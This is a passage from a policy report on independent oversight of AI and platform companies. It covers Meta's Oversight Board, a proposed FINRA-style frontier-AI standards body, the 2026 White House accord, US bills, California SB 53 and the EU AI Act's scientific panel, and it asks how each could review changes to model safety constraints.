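The board's members are much better protected. The board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) allows 11 to 40 members, who serve three-year terms for up to nine years. Meta chose the first co-chairs, and together they chose the other founding members. Now a committee of members finds candidates, the whole board votes on them, and the trustees appoint or reject those it selects. The trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision about content.

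Reappointment is a little less secure. The June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) automatically renew members who have done the work in their contracts. But the trust agreement, which overrides the bylaws, also mentions decisions not to keep a member for another term. Both the company's individual managers and the trustees must agree to such a decision, but the same people hold both roles.

Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the board has its own staff, led by an executive director, to prepare cases and commission research. The co-chairs and the trustees approve its budget together.

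### From an appeal to a ruling

A user who has lost an appeal within Meta, whether they posted the content or reported it, has 15 days to appeal to the board. Meta can also refer difficult cases. A committee of board members chooses which cases to hear, normally within 90 days, and looks for those that could guide many later decisions. The staff assign each case at random to five members, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. Every board member sees the draft ruling, and a majority of the board can send the case to a new panel.

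The panel can consult outside experts and ask Meta for information. Meta may decline if it decides the panel does not reasonably need the information, or if it has technical, legal, privacy or safety objections. Private messages and WhatsApp are outside the board's remit, though the remit has grown. In late 2025 the board took its first case about Meta's disabling of accounts, according to Meta's half-yearly *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

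| | Ruling on a case | Policy recommendation or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A user appeals or Meta refers the case | The board adds it to a ruling, or Meta asks for it |
| Must Meta follow it? | Yes, unless doing so could break the law | No |
| Deadline for Meta | Seven days to carry it out | 60 days to reply in public |
| Reach | The post, and identical posts in a similar context where Meta can find and act on them | The rules for all users |

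In September 2026 the board ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta had left up the video of the councillor, which contained hate speech against refugees. The board also called Meta's deepfake rules fundamentally inadequate and made nine recommendations (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). Meta had to take down the posts, but it could leave its rules unchanged as long as it replied to the recommendations.

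### How much advice Meta takes

By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions. The best-known measure of its influence is that Meta adopts about three-quarters of its recommendations, but people who quote this figure mean different things by it.

According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% were complete, in progress or, by Meta's account, things it already did. Meta had refused, dropped or not yet settled the other 82 or so. The board's homepage, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), lists 60% of recommendations as complete or in progress. Much of the gap may come from leaving out work that Meta says it was already doing. Neither figure separates full from partial adoption or shows how many recommendations Meta refused.

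By the end of 2025, Meta had counted 326 replies to the board. In an appendix on the recommendations it was still tracking, Meta listed 21 entries as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term work and two as needing no further updates. Some entries combine several similar recommendations.

Meta has marked some recommendations complete without doing everything the board asked. The board wanted Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It would consider this done once Meta supplied a list of the earlier users and showed that at least 75% had received access in time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, and opened a new application portal. It then marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete. Similarly, when the board asked Meta to add a separate section to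 its reports on government requests to remove health misinformation, Meta pointed to its existing reports and closed the matter.

Some of the board's advice has changed what users see. Meta began labelling AI-generated content after the board recommended it. It also now tells more people when it has removed their posts because a government reported them as illegal. Turner reports that the rate of these notices rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These improvements are useful, though they required little of Meta. Meta can also adopt only the convenient part of a recommendation, which the FDA cannot do with a yes-or-no vote.

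### The January 2025 rule change

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen several content rules. Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, would replace the outside organisations that had checked facts. Meta also dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as household objects. Its automated systems would stop looking for less serious violations and concentrate on terrorism, child sexual exploitation, fraud and similar content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the old system had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta gave no examples or error rates to support this.

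Meta did not ask the board for an advisory opinion first, and neither the charter nor the bylaws required it to. The public record does not make clear whether any member heard about the plan informally. Meta can remove a rule that the board applies without anyone's consent, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to amend the bylaws in a way that takes away one of the board's powers. That consent requirement is much stronger protection than the advance notice given to OpenAI's committee.

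The board responded that April with a group of rulings and 17 recommendations. GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* reports that the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes in haste and urged it to assess their "potential adverse effects". The board also asked for better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment. The rulings could decide what happened to the posts in those cases but could not restore fact-checking or the old rules.

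The board also recommended that Meta keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume where false information could endanger the public. It asked Meta to provide an update every six months and publish the results. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

Meta did consult the board about the next step, taking Community Notes to other countries, and the board accepted its request for an opinion in November 2025. According to Turner, Meta asked which factors to consider in the expansion and how to weigh them. It did not ask whether it should have ended fact-checking, much as the FDA can narrow the questions it puts to its advisers. The board answered in March 2026 and went further than Meta might have liked. Its review suggested that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checking, according to finanzen.at's *Meta Gets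 Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), a summary of CNET's coverage.

The board did not give its opinion on the largest loosening of Meta's rules since the board was created until three months after Meta announced it. Some people think the old rules suppressed too much legitimate speech, and an elected government might have agreed. But Meta did not have to show anyone its evidence before changing the rules. If the change had been reviewed in advance, the reviewers could at least have asked for the missing error rates.

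### Money and staff

Meta paid $150 million into the trust in 2022. Two years later the board told some employees that their jobs were at risk, according to GigaLaw's *Meta Plans to Reduce Number of Staff Working on Oversight Board*.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Platformer mentioned the cuts alongside Meta's need to save money for AI infrastructure, and nobody has shown that Meta was punishing the board for its criticism.

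On 28 May the board announced additional funding from Meta. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza wrote that the payment would secure the board's operations through 2028, and that Meta had renewed its promise to refer cases and answer recommendations. Neither Meta nor the board disclosed the amount, but Reuters put it at $13 million, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is less than a tenth of the 2022 payment, though the trust may still hold some of the earlier money. Meta has made no public commitment for 2029.

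One option Platformer described was a break with Meta, after which the trust would create a new body to serve other platforms. The trust's purpose now allows this, because the current agreement covers "one or more online platforms", while the purpose in Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019) covered only Facebook's own services. But the trustees still need Meta's consent to form a new company or to move the money to another trust.

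The board does not seem to have become timid, since it strongly criticized the deepfake rules less than four months after the new funding arrived. But a shrinking budget can weaken the board even if no one's opinion changes, because a smaller staff can't prepare as many cases.

### Should AI companies copy it?

Two of the board's members, the lawyers Yoshino and Lemos, think AI companies need a similar body. Their *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) responds to an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for both legislation and self-governance. They agree that laws are necessary but think legislators will always be a generation of technology behind. In the meantime, they want frontier developers to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. They say such a body should have, at a minimum, irrevocable funding and members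 from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. The company should have to respond publicly to both the body's binding decisions and its advice.

Yoshino and Lemos contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they call innovative but almost completely opaque. The criticism is fair. The Oversight Board publishes its trust agreement, bylaws and reasoning, so outsiders can find the weak points in its independence. Yoshino and Lemos admit that their board is a work in progress. They also have a stake in the idea, since the board may need other clients after 2028.

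Their second requirement is that the overseers apply standards that a company cannot change for day-to-day convenience. This is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the board's history, because one of their examples is Meta's community standards, which Meta rewrote in January 2025 without asking the board for an opinion. Their other example is international human rights law, which no company can change.

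They would also keep the division between binding rulings and advice. A virologist whose questions a model had refused could appeal, and the board could order the developer to answer them. If the developer then decided to relax the refusal rule for every verified laboratory, the board could only comment. An AI company that wanted real oversight of changes to constraints would have to add a rule that Meta never accepted, such as requiring the board's consent before any significant loosening.

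Speed is another difficulty. The board can take 90 days to select a case and another 90 to rule, and Meta can take seven more to comply, so a user may wait 187 days after appealing. Anthropic, by comparison, changed its safety policy at least three times in the first seven months of 2026. The board has a 30-day procedure for urgent cases, but even that would be long for a company about to launch a model. Meta can still take down a post after a late ruling, but a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

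An AI board that relied on appeals would also hear mostly about constraints that were too tight. Anyone who sees a harmful public post can report it, but conversations with a chatbot are private. People whose requests the model refused would complain, while someone who got help with a weapon would not, and the potential victims would never know. The board could correct this by having its own staff sample conversations, with privacy protections, or by requiring the developer to refer suspected failures.

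Under the board's charter, members should be able to explain decisions based on a set of rules and should know about free expression, safety, privacy and technology. This background suits disputes about speech and would suit some about chatbots, such as whether they avoid political topics too readily, but it does not equip members to judge technical safety tests. Human rights law offers little help with those tests either. Outside experts could advise a panel, but an AI board would also need technical members and staff of its own.

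Dependence on a single funder may be the easiest weakness to reduce. Several developers could pay into one trust, although a voluntary member could still leave after a ruling that hurt it. A better contract would require each annual payment to fund the board's work five years later. If a developer stopped paying, the board would still have full funding and authority over it for several more years, as long as the developer could not also cancel that authority.

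## Public bodies proposed or created for frontier AI in the United States and the European Union

A public body could review a developer's decisions without the developer's consent, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which has only the authority Meta agreed to give it. In 2026 the US government considered an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI but has so far adopted only voluntary commitments. European Union law provides for a panel of up to 60 independent scientists. Neither arrangement lets outside experts block a change to an AI system's safety constraints.

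### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Testers would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The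 body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

In its second stage, the body would have binding authority over releases. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis does not say how many, who would appoint them or who could remove them. Most of the body's funding would probably come from industry.

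The plan covers new models and does not mention changes to a developer's constraints. In the virology example, the developer could submit a model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses, pass the tests, and then relax the refusals for verified laboratories a month after launch. Developers would have to help fix critical vulnerabilities discovered after release, but deliberately relaxed refusals are not vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

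### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation formed in 2007. A brokerage firm that deals with the public must generally join it, pay its fees and follow its rules. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend and expel its members, which number more than 3,000.

Its board must have more public governors than industry governors. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends, so the public majority largely chooses its own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

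The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It conducts inspections, hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can remove a governor for serious misconduct. FINRA must also submit proposed rule changes to the SEC. For most major changes, the SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments and then approves or rejects it, which can take up to 240 days.

FINRA also reviews some changes at brokerage firms, and these reviews are more relevant to AI constraints than its tests for new members. When a firm joins, FINRA can write restrictions into its membership agreement, such as a ban on holding customers' money. The firm then needs FINRA's approval to remove or loosen them. It also needs approval for other material changes to its business, although a safe harbour lets many firms grow a little without it. For example, a firm with ten or fewer people in sales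 can usually add ten more within a year.

FINRA's safe harbour resembles the nuclear rule 50.59 but is easier to apply because salespeople are easy to count. An AI standards body could copy FINRA's membership agreement, listing the safeguards that were running when a model passed its tests and requiring the developer to return to the body before weakening any of them. Hassabis's plan would need only a short addition to cover this.

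FINRA's record also shows what can happen when an overseer's authority is too narrow. A committee FINRA appointed in 2009 found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's companies. The certificates were part of a fraud of about $7 billion. Staff did not pursue the warnings partly because they doubted whether the certificates were securities within their jurisdiction. This looks more like timidity about jurisdiction than capture. A body with authority only over tests before release could ignore warnings about a loosened refusal rule for the same reason.

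### Does the analogy hold?

The most detailed critique is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former or current specialists in technology policy, two of whom advised federal agencies on AI. They accept that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer but think its success depends on details nobody has settled.

Their first concern is independence. They compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They acknowledge that FINRA's public majority is meant to address this problem, but warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities move away from the public's.

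The comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair to FINRA, because an issuer could switch to another agency but a broker has no alternative to FINRA. Industry funding is riskier for AI, however. FINRA has 3,000 members and can offend almost any one of them without much risk to itself. A body for frontier AI might depend on half a dozen companies, and during the voluntary stage each could stop paying or stop sharing its models.

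A related problem is that developers now decide which evaluators see a model, usually under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose combining multiyear funding and model access in one agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would include unreleased models, like the ones behind the Hugging Face attack.

The analogy is weakest on measurement. An examiner can compare a broker's capital with a fixed minimum, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model is deceptive or how much it would help someone make a weapon. Benchmarks become too easy for newer models, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certified system may change within a week. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring them continuously instead of certifying one version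 of a model. They do not discuss changes to safety constraints specifically, but continuous monitoring would be much more likely to catch such a change than a test before launch.

They also propose dividing the work. Neutral funders would pay for the standards, industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a public-interest record would do the evaluations. They suggest pairing an organisation such as RAND, which has experience of classified research, with a civil liberties group. This would keep companies from paying the people who define "safe". But three organisations would have to coordinate within 30 days, which may be difficult if a test result is disputed.

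Two of the objections to the proposed body have no real parallel in finance. Early access to every leading model would make it an attractive target for foreign spies, and some of its results would be secret. Allied governments might also refuse to accept international standards from an American body funded by American companies. Under the proposal, allies and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

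Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws a similar lesson from finance, that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. American courts may also require public oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion, reasoning that a private body probably may not make such a decision alone. A private AI body that blocked a release could face the same objection, so a government agency would have to review its veto. After the 2026 removal rulings, the president can probably dismiss the heads of that agency.

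### From a draft order to a voluntary accord

An executive order in June set up a review of up to 30 days before the release of frontier models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But that same month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two most advanced models, and OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing a model called Sol. Both companies considered the interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story.

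The United States could therefore already stop a frontier model, but no independent board had to agree that doing so was justified. Developers wanted a more predictable process. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and by mid-July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Claims Journal reports that the plan would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting standards. Nobody had settled how the regulator would be funded, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

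The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis. He told Axios that he hoped to see the body working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But the administration was divided about formal controls. Sriram Krishnan, its departing AI adviser, had said earlier in July that the administration would not require licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

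The idea survived in a weaker form. The White House set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reported in October that Clayton may allow the industry to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton would know how to supervise one, because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. By early December, the administration did not appear to have announced such a body, and Hassabis's timetable looked unachievable.

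### The four layers of the White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The leaders of Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

The accord describes four layers of oversight within each company. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the task force. Stan (2026) lists these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

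| Layer | What it should do | What the company agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor dangerous abilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
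| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of the layers has an explicit power to stop a release or a constraint change. The board committee comes closest, because it must make sure problems get fixed and could reasonably ask to delay a launch until they are. Whether management must obey depends on each company's own rules. OpenAI's safety committee already has such a power over releases, so this layer may add little there.

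The auditor tests whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, but the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it replaces human review of suspicious conversations with a cheaper automated check, the auditor can give the check a good report as long as it works as designed. The auditor does not have to assess whether the company should have made the replacement. The minimum standards due in January have the same problem, since they are internal standards that each company could later lower.

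The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, as *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) points out. One company could hire a rigorous evaluator while another hired the firm that designed its controls, and both would keep the promise. Desai sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap is real. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, so the comparison with rating agencies fits the accord better than it fits FINRA. The commercial ethics boards that review drug trials have the same weakness.

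Desai recommends that auditors disclose their commercial ties before they start, publish their methods and the limits of their work, and submit to independent quality checks. These measures would let outsiders notice when a company had asked a very narrow question, but they would not give an auditor a veto. According to Stan, auditors have no deadline for finishing their first assessments.

The task force might eventually ask for more. It began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord states that it may make sense to turn its measures into law.

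### Who would have to prove what

A law could give a public body the power the accord lacks, but proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary review.

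The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was more cautious than Amodei's description. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate provision that would have overridden some state laws, because its wording was not precise enough.

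A court could protect developers from a president who wanted to punish them, which is a reasonable concern after the export controls in June. But the word "imminent" sets a very high standard. Anthropic's draft would write into law a burden of proof like the one the NRC's staff took on at Davis-Besse. That burden would be especially hard to meet for a constraint change, because relaxing one refusal rule might slightly raise the chance of an attack over several years, which no judge could call imminent.

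Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

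The government could test models without first proving anything to a court. The bill would bar developers who do not take part from deploying their models, but it would not bar those whose models do badly. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which would then decide whether a failed test should block a release. Because the bill relies on an existing department instead of an independent board, the president would control the people who run the tests.

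California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its published safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither needs the state's approval. The rule would have applied to a change such as Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, and it lets outsiders criticise what the developer publishes. It will not cover changes that leave the framework's text alone, as the one in the virology example might.

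### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has gone further in creating an independent expert body. Article 68 of its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's rules of March 2025 allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission invited applications that summer. It selects the members itself, and must consider their scientific expertise and aim for a fair balance of gender and geography.

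Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The independence rule is stricter than the FDA's, which allows waivers, but it will be hard to apply because companies fund so much academic research in the field. The Commission decides whether to renew members' two-year terms, so they have more reason to please it than to please a developer.

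The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, under Article 90. It can send one to the AI Office if it suspects either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, which carries extra duties.

The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and appoint panel members to help with the testing. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice after the Commission has imposed it.

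The Commission may use these powers after an alert but does not have to, so the panel has only advisory authority. Unlike the FDA's committees, however, the panel can raise a danger without being asked, including one that the AI Office has overlooked or would prefer to ignore.

The panel can issue an alert about a model that is already on the market, so it could do so after a change to the model's constraints. If a developer loosened a model's refusals and users began getting help with pathogens, the panel could report the risk without having to show that the model was new. But it would have difficulty finding out about the change, because providers do not have to notify it and it has no right to demand information from them. It can ask the Commission to request the information.

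The AI Office is better informed than the panel. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the office each update to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, along with a log explaining what changed and why. The office could routinely pass these logs to the panel, which would give independent experts an early look at formal changes, at least for companies that signed the code, which Meta refused to do.

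Article 90 and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026, too recently to have produced a record like that of the FDA committees. Researchers may struggle to compile such a record because the Act does not require the panel or the AI Office to publish alerts. Publishing a short summary of each alert and the Commission's response would let researchers study how often the Commission acts on the panel's alerts.

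| Design | Who chooses the reviewers | Can it stop a release? | Does it cover constraint changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified | Yes, once passing the tests becomes compulsory | Not mentioned |
| White House accord | Each company | Only if the company gives its board committee that power | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators need no licence | Yes, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Only if the change creates such a risk |
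| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer does not take part | No separate review |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No review panel | No | Yes, but only by publication within 30 days |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | No, but the Commission can act on its alert | Yes, if the panel learns of a resulting risk |

### Who would do the reviewing?

All of these designs need people who can test frontier models and are independent of the companies that build them, and there are few such people. Stanford University's AI Index found that about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, roughly the same share as stayed in universities. By 2022, about 71% went into industry and 20% into universities. Nguyen and colleagues consider people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource such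 a body would need.

Pay explains part of this. Most US civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic was advertising research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. The New York Times reported that year that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Few evaluators could get an offer close to that, but a government laboratory competes for people from the same small group.

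Britain has shown that a government can recruit good researchers if it pays more than usual. Its AI Security Institute has offered technical staff up to £145,000, well above most civil service salaries, and has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hiring should help the institute's competence but could weaken its independence, because people who came from a developer may share its outlook or expect to go back.

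The shortage also affects private auditors. METR alone already examines two of the six companies that signed the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, and all six promised to hire their auditors by 31 December. Accounting and cybersecurity firms can supply more people quickly, but Desai acknowledges that experience in checking a company's controls is not enough to judge how a model behaves, and that technical evaluators may know little about auditing. A sound assessment would usually need both kinds of expertise.

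For frontier AI, industry funding is the easiest part of the FINRA model to defend. FINRA sets its own salaries and does not need money from Congress to hire examiners. Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in its first full budget, which would not have paid for a large team at industry salaries, let alone the computing power for tests. A compulsory levy on developers could pay for both.

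Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to be a lasting profession rather than a route to a job at a developer, supported by scholarships in return for public service, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules. These rules could make recruitment harder at first, because a researcher who must wait two years before joining a developer gives up a great deal of money, and many would refuse the job. The body could use part of the levy to pay former reviewers during the waiting period, which would cost far less than matching developers' salaries throughout their careers.
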